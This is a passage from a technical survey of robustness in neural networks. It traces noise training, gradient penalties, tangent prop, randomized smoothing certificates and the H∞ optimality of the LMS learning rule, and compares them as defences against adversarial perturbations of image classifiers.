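A companion report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), compares training with noise to computing the penalty directly. It uses data about the flow of oil through pipelines, with ten noisy copies of each data point. When the training algorithm processes the whole data set at every step, the copies multiply the amount of computation, while the penalty adds relatively little. Bishop therefore recommended the penalty over training with noise for most applications. Researchers in digit recognition were already trying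 direct penalties on the input gradient.

### Conditions and objections

The argument requires small noise, plentiful data and a flexible model. If the noise is large, the neglected terms of the expansion matter. If the model isn't flexible enough to get close to ⟨t|x⟩, the second-derivative term doesn't vanish.

The need for data is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose there are only two training examples, x = 0 with answer 0 and x = 1 with answer 1, and the noise is normally distributed. For a noisy input z, the best prediction is the probability that z came from the second example:

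$$y(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-2z)/(2\eta^2)}}$$

With η = 0.1, the noise smooths this function only near the two examples. The function is almost perfectly flat around both, so the penalty on its derivatives there is close to zero, but halfway between them its slope is 25, compared with 1 for a straight line through the two points.

An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, objected to the equivalence itself, concluding that input noise produces penalties "related to, but distinct from" those of regularisation. The difficulty is that a term can be zero at a point and still have a slope there, and the slope affects where the minimum lies. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a long line and the right answer is x². Training on noisy inputs then gives the function x² + η², while minimising the squared error plus Bishop's penalty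 gives x² + 2η². The penalty therefore smooths the curve twice as much as the noise does. This discrepancy is of order η², as large as the effect the formula is meant to describe. Bishop's result is thus a good guide to the kind of smoothing that noise produces, but in general not to the exact amount.

An also compared input noise with other kinds. Weak noise on the network's outputs adds only a constant to the objective, so it can't improve generalisation. In simulations, input noise helped on both a regression and a classification problem, while noise on the weights helped only with classification.

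Wu and Moody (1996), in *A Smoothing Regularizer for Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a related penalty by asking what a network should minimise during training if random perturbations will affect its data later. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty is the square of γ‖U‖‖V‖, where U and V are the matrices of weights out of and into that layer, respectively, and γ is the maximum slope of the units' activation function. They tested it by fitting a known curve from a few noisy points. With 11 points and the lowest noise level, the error was 0.020, compared with 0.037 for weight decay, and the new penalty also did better in the eight other settings. These are best-case figures, since Wu and Moody chose the strength of each penalty by its error against the true curve.

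Wu and Moody wanted better predictions, but their penalty also limits the effect of any input change, random or deliberate. A change of length ρ can move the output by at most γ‖U‖‖V‖ρ. Bishop's penalty gives no such limit because it is an average over the data, so the output can still change sharply near some inputs.

### Why noise is not protection against an opponent

A smaller input gradient sounds like what a defence needs. A linear model shows how little of it random noise buys. Let the model's prediction be w·x and let r = w·x − t be its error on some example. Noise of variance η² changes the expected squared error to

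$$E\big[(r+w\cdot\xi)^2\big]=r^2+\eta^2\|w\|^2$$

An opponent who can add any δ of length at most ρ will point it along w, in whichever direction makes the error larger:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}(r+w\cdot\delta)^2=r^2+2\rho\,|r|\,\|w\|+\rho^2\|w\|^2$$

For example, take r = 0.5, ‖w‖ = 1 and 784 inputs. An opponent with ρ = 1 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 2.25. Random noise has a typical length of about η√784 = 28η, so noise with a typical length of 1 has η = 1/28. It raises the squared error to only about 0.251 on average, so training on it does very little to reduce the model's weights.

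The designer could increase the noise until η = ρ, which would make the squared-weight terms equal, but the noise would then be 28 times as long as the opponent's perturbation. The expected loss under noise would still lack the term 2ρ|r|‖w‖, which dominates when ρ is small because halving ρ halves it but divides ρ²‖w‖² by four.

The same factor of 28 appears when comparing the lengths of adversarial and random perturbations that change a classifier's answer. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance 1 from an input with 784 entries. An opponent can cross it with a perturbation just over length 1 by moving straight towards it. Random noise mostly runs parallel to the boundary. If each entry of the noise has standard deviation 1, the whole noise vector has a length of about 28, but its component towards the boundary also has standard deviation 1, so the noise crosses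 the boundary only about 16 per cent of the time.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this comparison to curved boundaries. They studied how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. For linear classifiers with d inputs, this distance is, with high probability, on the order of √d times the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. They proved that this also holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are flat enough. They measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the place where the boundary bends most sharply.

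Fawzi and colleagues also considered an opponent who can perturb the input only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The smallest perturbation in that subspace that changes the classification is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one in the full d-dimensional input space. If m is 1 per cent of d, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as long, and in a large image it may still be too faint to see. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network classified the resulting image as a pineapple.

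They checked the formula on four combinations of network and data set, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The measured lengths were on average within 10 per cent of the predictions, even for subspaces with only a hundredth of the dimensions. The formula is less secure for a single random direction, because the theorem then requires a far flatter boundary. With 784 inputs, the radius of the ball must be more than 3,900 times the distance to the boundary. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, also derived the √d scaling for normally and uniformly distributed noise, and found that the bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

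### Turning noise into a guarantee

The distance to a boundary can also be calculated from how often large noise changes the label. For a flat boundary at distance D and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, the label stays the same with probability p = Φ(D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The distance is therefore D = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the formula can still serve as a guarantee. Their method builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an input, it makes many copies, adds independent normally distributed noise to each, runs them all through the existing classifier and returns the most common label. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had proposed this as a defence with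 a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues showed that if the winning label has probability p, above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote.

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. All that is known about it is that it gives label A with probability at least p when the noise is centred on x. An opponent shifts the centre by δ. Among all classifiers consistent with p, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that classifier the probability of A falls to

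$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. This radius is the best possible because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the winning share from 99 to about 91 per cent at worst, and one of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50 per cent. For a standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, the noise has a length of about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such large random changes drown out the small deliberate one.

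A radius of 1.16 is small. A perturbation of length 1 can change one colour value of a pixel from one extreme to the other, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. But changing all 150,528 values by one level gives a perturbation of length about 1.5, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The exact value of p can't be computed for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound by sampling. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, because the bound on p stays slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

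The theorem applies to any base classifier, but it is useful only if the base classifier recognises very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy inputs, much as Sietsma and Dow had done, although they did not cite Bishop. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares training on clean and noisy images for an earlier version of smoothing that uses uniform noise and certifies against ℓ1 perturbations. It reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to a given radius. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, base classifiers trained on clean images gave a certified accuracy of 10.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, while those trained on noisy images gave 69.8 per cent.

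On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3. The larger radii required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 per cent for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44 per cent for the one used at radius 3.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later improvement came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them, an idea that also has roots in the early experiments. A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct clean data from a corrupted version, and *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* describes it as using the same principle as Sietsma and Dow's input noise. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, also learn from deliberately corrupted images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues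 cleaned the copies with a ready-made diffusion model, ran a ready-made classifier on them and took the vote, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71 per cent. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier in the proof.

This arrangement remains the starting point for current work. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses it with a classifier that is right on 88.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model's estimate of the noise is somewhat inaccurate, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on, and the difference grows with the noise level. To correct this, they use a form of adversarial training: they search for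 the noise that, after denoising, most impairs the classifier's predictions, and train the classifier on the resulting images. This achieved the best certified accuracy to date against ℓ2 perturbations on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits.

In 2026, researchers have also reduced the computation needed for sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that follows the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. It certifies nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing and with higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then lowers the predictions by a calibrated amount to keep them conservative. One pass through this network replaces thousands of noisy evaluations, with almost the same certified accuracy. This saves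 the most computation when many inputs must be certified with the same model, because preparing the second network still requires the slow sampling.

The main alternative to smoothing uses no noise. It limits a network's Lipschitz constant K, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. If a two-class network decides by the sign of its output f(x), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the answer. This guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing's is only highly probable. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K, much like Wu and Moody's product of weight norms, but for deep networks the bound is often far too high to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the bound tight by building the network from operations that preserve lengths, such as rotations. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had no more than 32 million parameters and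 did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz-based models. The gains had not levelled off as the networks grew.

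## Penalising sensitivity in handwritten digit recognition

By the time Bishop recommended penalising a network's sensitivity directly instead of training it on noise, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun (then spelled Le Cun) had been doing something similar for several years with networks that read handwritten characters. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, presented a training method that keeps the output from changing much when the input changes slightly. They wanted to improve accuracy on characters the network had not seen before, not to protect it from an opponent.

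### Double backpropagation

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation. After computing the output and the loss, the algorithm works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find how the loss would change with each weight, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the calculation continues one step further, to the input, it also yields the input gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how the loss would change with each pixel. Drucker and LeCun added the squared length of this gradient to the objective:

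$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this sum requires calculating how the length of the input gradient depends on each weight, which takes a second round of backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the forward and backward passes as a single network of twice the depth. The second round is ordinary backpropagation through this longer network.

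A single unit is enough to show the steps. Let its weights be w, its output y = g(w·x), the correct answer t and the loss ½(y − t)².

1. The forward pass computes the weighted sum z = w·x and the output y = g(z).
2. The backward pass computes a = (y − t)g′(z), the derivative of the loss with respect to z. The gradient for the weights is ax, and the input gradient is aw. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is therefore R = a²‖w‖².
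3. The second round starts from R and goes back through step 2. With a held fixed, the derivative of R with respect to w is 2a²w. With w held fixed, its derivative with respect to a is 2a‖w‖².
4. It then goes back through step 1, because a also depends on w by way of z. The derivative of a with respect to z is g′(z)² + (y − t)g″(z).

Together these give the gradient of the penalty:

$$\nabla_w R=2a^2w+2a\|w\|^2\big[g'(z)^2+(y-t)\,g''(z)\big]\,x$$

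If w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), t = 0 and g(z) = z, the output is 1, so a = 1. The ordinary weight gradient is then (1, 1), the input gradient is (2, −1), and the penalty, which is the squared length of the input gradient, is 5. The penalty's gradient is (4, −2) + (10, 10) = (14, 8). Moving against (4, −2) brings both weights closer to zero, and moving against (10, 10) reduces the error.

According to Etmann, the whole procedure takes about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation for a network with many layers. Drucker and LeCun worked out the formulas by hand for networks with one hidden layer, a task that *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) calls tedious. With modern software, the same task takes a couple of lines of code.

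Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reported that double backpropagation significantly improved performance on several test sets and with several network designs, especially designs that already performed very well with ordinary backpropagation. The method also produced smaller weights, which kept the units in the middle part of their activation curves, where the curves are nearly straight.

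### Shifts, rotations and distorted digits

Double backpropagation discourages sensitivity to every change in the input, but a digit recogniser must be sensitive to some changes, such as the extra strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. It should ignore others, such as a small shift or rotation of the whole digit. In *Tangent Prop* (1991), Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed penalising sensitivity only to changes the designer knows to be irrelevant.

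To find the direction that corresponds to a rotation, their method rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides by the angle. The result is a tangent vector, which shows how fast each pixel changes as the rotation begins. Consider a strip of five pixels with brightness 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. If the pattern moves slightly to the right, the left side of the peak gets darker and the right side brighter, and the tangent vector is (0, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). With tangent vectors t₁, …, tₖ for k kinds of transformation, the penalty on an image x is

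$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|J(x)\,t_i\|^2$$

where J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a linear unit looking at the strip, the penalty is zero whenever the second and third weights have the same sum as the fourth and fifth. The weights are otherwise free.

Small transformations combine by addition, so a network that ignores small horizontal and vertical shifts also ignores small diagonal ones. Simard and colleagues used six tangent vectors to cover every linear change of coordinates in an image, including rotation and stretching. Their images had 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 input dimensions, so at least 250 independent directions around each training image carried no penalty. Leaving these directions unpenalised is sensible for reading digits, but an opponent could alter an image along any of them.

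Tangent propagation, with penalties for sensitivity to horizontal and vertical shifts, generalised better than ordinary backpropagation in a test on 480 handwritten digits. The networks were trained on between 10 and 320 of the digits and tested on a separate 160.

The obvious alternative was to train on shifted and rotated copies of the training images. By an argument like Bishop's, small random shifts add roughly the same penalty, since a random shift is noise along a tangent vector. Simard and colleagues objected that the copies are so similar to the originals that the network learns little from each one. They compared the two methods on a toy problem, a function of one variable with three flat stretches. The network trained on three points, with a penalty on the slope at each, converged after 1,300 passes through the data, while the one trained on nine points spread over the flat stretches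 needed 8,000. Each pass was also faster with the penalty, so training was about ten times faster overall.

Distorted copies are simpler to use, though, and by 1998 LeCun's group was training LeNet-5 on them. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. After training on the 60,000 digits of the MNIST training set, it misread 0.95 per cent of the test digits. The group then added 540,000 copies distorted by random shifts, scaling, squeezing and shearing, and the error fell to 0.8 per cent, or 82 of the 10,000 test digits. The improvement was only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the error rates, about 0.1 percentage points. A simpler, fully connected network with 300 hidden units improved more, from 4.7 to 3.6 per cent.

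The group cared about resistance to noise because software that cuts a handwritten line into separate characters often leaves bits of underlining or a neighbouring digit in the image. They estimated that LeNet-5 could read digits accurately when their size varied by up to a factor of two, when they were shifted up or down by up to half their height, and when they were tilted by up to 30 degrees. They demonstrated resistance to random noise only, by training a version on digits in which every pixel had a 10 per cent chance of flipping between black and white, then showing examples of very noisy digits that it read correctly.

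### From the input gradient to the worst-case loss

Drucker and LeCun's penalty also has a direct connection to worst-case perturbations. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\ \approx\ L(x)+\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose an opponent may change each pixel by at most ε, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Each term of the sum is largest when the opponent moves its pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, and it is then ε times the absolute value of the derivative. Adding up the terms gives

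$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\ \approx\ L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The maximising perturbation is ε times the sign of each entry of the input gradient. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as an attack in 2014, calling it the fast gradient sign method. The right-hand side is an ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty, so adversarial training against small ℓ∞ perturbations is, to first order, the same as penalising the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) also point this out in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*.

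If the limit is on the ℓ2 norm instead, the opponent's best move is along the gradient, and the loss rises by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. Two gradients with the same ℓ2 norm can have very different ℓ1 norms. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the loss has a derivative of 0.01 with respect to each. The gradient then has an ℓ2 norm of 0.28 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.84. Another gradient, with a single entry of 0.28 and zeros elsewhere, has the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ1 norm of only 0.28. Drucker and LeCun's penalty is the same for both, but an opponent who can change every pixel a little raises the loss 28 times as much with the first. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, therefore penalised the squared ℓ2 norm to defend against ℓ2 attacks and the squared ℓ1 norm to defend against ℓ∞ attacks.

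Finlay and Oberman also found a way to avoid the second derivatives. Their method computes the input gradient once, takes a short step of length h in the corresponding direction d, and estimates the size of the gradient from the rise in the loss, (L(x + hd) − L(x))/h. It treats d as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to train on this estimate. This is close to adversarial training. If d is the sign of the gradient and h = ε, adding ε times the estimate to L(x) gives exactly L(x + εd), the loss on an input altered by the fast gradient sign method.

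### Rediscovery and revival as a defence

Researchers returned to gradient penalties repeatedly, often for reasons unrelated to adversaries. Some used them to find flat minima, which are large connected regions of weights where the training error stays low. Contractive autoencoders, introduced in 2011, penalise the derivatives of an encoder so that similar inputs receive similar codes. Gradient penalties were also used to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* returned to Drucker and LeCun's original aim. On a reduced version of CIFAR-10, Drucker and LeCun's penalty, by then also known as DataGrad, improved on the baseline, but a newer penalty on the gradient of a random combination of the outputs did better. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* penalises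 the derivatives of all the outputs and reports better robustness and larger margins (the distances between data points and class boundaries).

The most direct revival of double backpropagation was *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which tested it as a defence against adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of a suggestion that it might work for this purpose, but of no analysis of how well it worked. Lyu, Huang and Liang had proposed a family of gradient penalties for the same purpose in 2015. Ross and Doshi-Velez used MNIST, photographs of house numbers and images of letters in various typefaces. They compared the penalty with adversarial training, using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities.

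The penalised networks did best against transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it on another. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to the size used in training, but the penalty was generally better for larger ones. Training with the penalty took slightly more than twice as long as ordinary training, and adversarial training took about three times as long. Networks trained with both methods at once were the most robust.

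The penalised networks seemed vulnerable, however, to attacks computed on them directly, and the resulting images fooled all the other networks equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training, but this depends heavily on transferred attacks, and an opponent who has a copy of the network can attack it directly. The comparison also used a weak version of adversarial training, with one large step instead of the repeated small ones that Mądry and colleagues used.

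Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalised networks made different kinds of mistakes. They used stronger attacks to make networks misread digits as other, chosen digits, then asked 11 people to name the most plausible digit in each image. For MNIST, people chose the attacker's target for 16.4 per cent of the images made to fool penalised networks, compared with 2.0 per cent for ordinary networks. This suggests that, to fool a penalised network, an attack more often had to change what the image looked like to a person, but the number of participants was small.

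### What a small gradient can hide

Ross and Doshi-Velez found with distillation that small gradients can make a network seem more robust than it is. On two of the three data sets, fast gradient sign attacks on the distilled networks failed completely. The networks' input gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when Ross and Doshi-Velez applied perturbations computed on other networks.

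A two-class network shows how this can happen. Let f(x) be its score for the correct class, so that it is right when f is positive, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−f)). The input gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{f}}\,\nabla_x f$$

Multiplying all the scores by 50 changes no answers and leaves the boundary where it was, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Yet for an input with an original score of 1, the gradient shrinks by a factor of more than a billion billion, because the network now gives its answer a probability of almost 1. Distillation has a similar effect because it divides the scores by a constant (50 in these experiments) during training and omits the division afterwards.

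Scaling up the scores would lower Drucker and LeCun's penalty on some examples but raise it on others. If the original score was −1, the input was misclassified, and its gradient grows almost 70-fold. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw both effects in the distilled networks. Most gradients vanished, but a few grew so much that the average was the highest of all the networks they compared.

With the squared-error loss, double backpropagation can also miss a network's sensitivity to its input. In the one-unit example, the input gradient is aw, and a is zero whenever the output is exactly right. With weights of (200, −200), the input (1, 1) gives the correct output of 0, so the penalty is zero. But brightening one pixel by 0.01 changes the output to 2 or −2. Bishop's penalty would detect this sensitivity because it measures the derivatives of the output instead of the loss. Seck, Loosli and Canu were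 also concerned that double backpropagation has little effect once a network classifies an example well, and chose to penalise the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient.

Seck, Loosli and Canu cite the objection that double backpropagation "only provides constraints very near training examples", and this limitation remains even if the penalty measures something else. A network can be flat at the training examples and steep in between, like the function fitted to two noisy points in the discussion of Bishop's formula. If the steep part lies within the opponent's limit, the penalty gives no protection.

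### A closer match on ImageNet

How much this matters in practice depends on how sharply real networks curve. Until recently, gradient penalties had done poorly compared with adversarial training on large data sets, which suggested that it mattered a lot. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) showed that much of the gap had another cause.

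They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and ε times the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient. This is the first-order formula for the worst-case loss, apart from the weights and a correction for the scale of the pixels. They trained it only on unaltered images. They compared it with state-of-the-art adversarial training that takes three steps to find each perturbation. They attacked the test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly. The attacks are limited in the ℓ∞ norm, so a limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 4 of its 255 steps.

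| Training | Unaltered images | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At the largest limit, the penalty achieved 92 per cent of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 63 per cent of the computation. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 percentage points. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. At a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.60 per cent with the penalty and 42.05 per cent with adversarial training, but the penalised network was about eight percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

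The experience with distillation raises the worry that the penalty merely made the network's gradients useless to an attacker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They used AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. They also tried perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, which should do more damage than direct attacks if the penalty had only made the gradients useless. These transferred perturbations did less damage, leaving accuracy at 63.59 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent under the same attack computed directly on the penalised network. Doubling the number of steps in most of the AutoAttack attacks made almost no difference.

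Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the earlier failures largely to the activation function. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape without the sharp corner. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, both ways with each of the three functions.

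| Activation | Penalty: unaltered images | Penalty: limit 4/255 | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The formula for the one-unit example suggests why. The training algorithm uses g″, the rate at which the activation's slope changes, to reduce the penalty. For a ReLU, g″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The algorithm therefore can't account for the abrupt change in the input gradient when a small change in the weights pushes a unit past the corner. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it needs only first derivatives.

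Etmann had argued that these jumps would matter little in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples and the average is smoother. He demonstrated this on a network with 13 hidden units fitted to a sine curve. The ImageNet results suggest that averaging is not enough for a large network with a strong penalty. Even with smooth activations, training collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or if the algorithm did not adapt its step sizes, so these settings may also have contributed to the earlier failures.

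Behaviour away from the data points still accounts for part of the remaining gap. On unaltered images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost identical input gradients, with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.31 for both. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then moved the images gradually towards their attacked versions. The loss and the gradient rose for both networks, but faster for the penalised one. Its curvature also increased sharply just outside the starting point. They suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the unaltered images. When they started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at adversarially perturbed images, robust accuracy rose slightly, from 56.12 to 56.49 per cent.

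## A learning rule with a guarantee against any disturbance

A gradient penalty acts only near the training examples and gives no guarantee even there. In 1993, three engineers showed that one of the oldest learning rules in use has an exact worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers disturbances during learning, but not inputs altered afterwards.

The rule is least mean squares (LMS), which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. Engineers use it in adaptive filters, which keep adjusting to a signal as it arrives, for example to cancel background noise or to undo the distortion of a communication channel. At step i, the filter receives an input xᵢ and predicts xᵢ·wᵢ₋₁ with its current weights. It then sees the target dᵢ and corrects the weights:

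$$w_i = w_{i-1}+\mu\,(d_i-x_i\cdot w_{i-1})\,x_i$$

The number μ is the step size. The correction is a step down the gradient of the squared error on the latest example, so LMS is backpropagation for a single linear unit. LMS is an online method that uses each example once, in order of arrival.

For three decades, engineers regarded LMS as an approximation to exact least squares that needed less computation. They had also noticed that it often performed better than the exact method when conditions changed. In *LMS is H∞ optimal*, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath offered an explanation by showing that LMS exactly solves a different problem, one from control theory.

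### Energy in and energy out

Here, the energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values. The H∞ norm of a system is the square root of the largest factor by which the system can multiply the energy of an input. The control theorist George Zames proposed it in 1981 as a criterion for systems whose disturbances the designer can't describe statistically.

If a system adds each input to the one before it, independent random inputs of +1 and −1 sometimes cancel and sometimes reinforce each other, and the output has twice the energy of the input on average. A long run of +1s comes out as a run of 2s, with nearly four times the energy. No input can raise the energy by more than a factor of four, so the H∞ norm, which is the square root of that limit, is 2.

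Suppose the adaptive filter's targets are dᵢ = xᵢ·w + vᵢ, where w is the unknown correct weight vector and vᵢ is a disturbance. *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm*, the full version of Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath's work, assumes nothing about v, which can be random, systematic or chosen by an adversary. The energy going in is Σvᵢ² plus the squared error of the initial weights divided by μ. The energy coming out is Σeᵢ², where eᵢ = xᵢ·w − xᵢ·wᵢ₋₁ is the undisturbed target minus the prediction.

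### The proof

Write uᵢ = w − wᵢ for the weight error after step i, so that eᵢ = xᵢ·uᵢ₋₁. The filter's observed error is dᵢ − xᵢ·wᵢ₋₁ = eᵢ + vᵢ, and the LMS rule becomes

$$u_i=u_{i-1}-\mu\,(e_i+v_i)\,x_i$$

Taking the squared length of both sides and dividing by μ gives

$$\frac{\|u_i\|^2}{\mu}=\frac{\|u_{i-1}\|^2}{\mu}-2e_i(e_i+v_i)+\mu\|x_i\|^2(e_i+v_i)^2$$

If μ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ 1, the last term is at most (eᵢ + vᵢ)². The last two terms together are then at most (eᵢ + vᵢ)(vᵢ − eᵢ), or vᵢ² − eᵢ², so

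$$e_i^2+\frac{\|u_i\|^2}{\mu}\ \le\ v_i^2+\frac{\|u_{i-1}\|^2}{\mu}$$

Adding up these inequalities cancels all the weight errors except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2\ \le\ \frac{\|u_0\|^2}{\mu}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2$$

LMS therefore never amplifies the energy of a disturbance. If the initial squared weight error is 4, μ is 0.5 and the disturbance has energy 10, the total squared prediction error is at most 4/0.5 + 10 = 18, however long the filter runs and whatever form the disturbance takes. Without any disturbance the bound is 8, so the errors must approach zero as the filter keeps running.

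No rule can guarantee an amplification below 1, provided the inputs don't fade away. Suppose an opponent chooses each vᵢ so that the target equals the initial prediction, xᵢ·w₀. The data are then the same as if w₀ were correct and there were no disturbance. In that case the energy going in would be zero, so a learner with any guarantee of this kind must keep predicting xᵢ·w₀. When w₀ is wrong, the learner's errors therefore have the same energy as the disturbance. As this energy grows, the initial weight error becomes negligible beside it, so the amplification approaches 1. Kearns and Li's proof also used two situations that the learner can't tell apart.

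The upper bound holds for any w, even if no true rule exists, because vᵢ can be defined as the difference between dᵢ and w's prediction. This brings the result close to online learning, where theorists compare a learner with the best predictor chosen in hindsight. *A Last-Step Regression Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Learning* (2013) uses this connection, building on an H∞ filter to derive an algorithm for targets that drift.

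A filter can be optimal in this sense without learning anything. If it may look at dᵢ before estimating the undisturbed answer, it can return dᵢ itself, which makes its error exactly vᵢ and its amplification exactly 1. Hassibi and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They answered that optimal filters can differ greatly by other standards, and that LMS is also optimal by a second standard. If the disturbances and the initial weight error are independent and Gaussian with suitable variances, LMS minimises the expected value of exp(½Σeᵢ²), which gives heavy weight to rare, very large totals of squared error.

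### What least squares does better and worse

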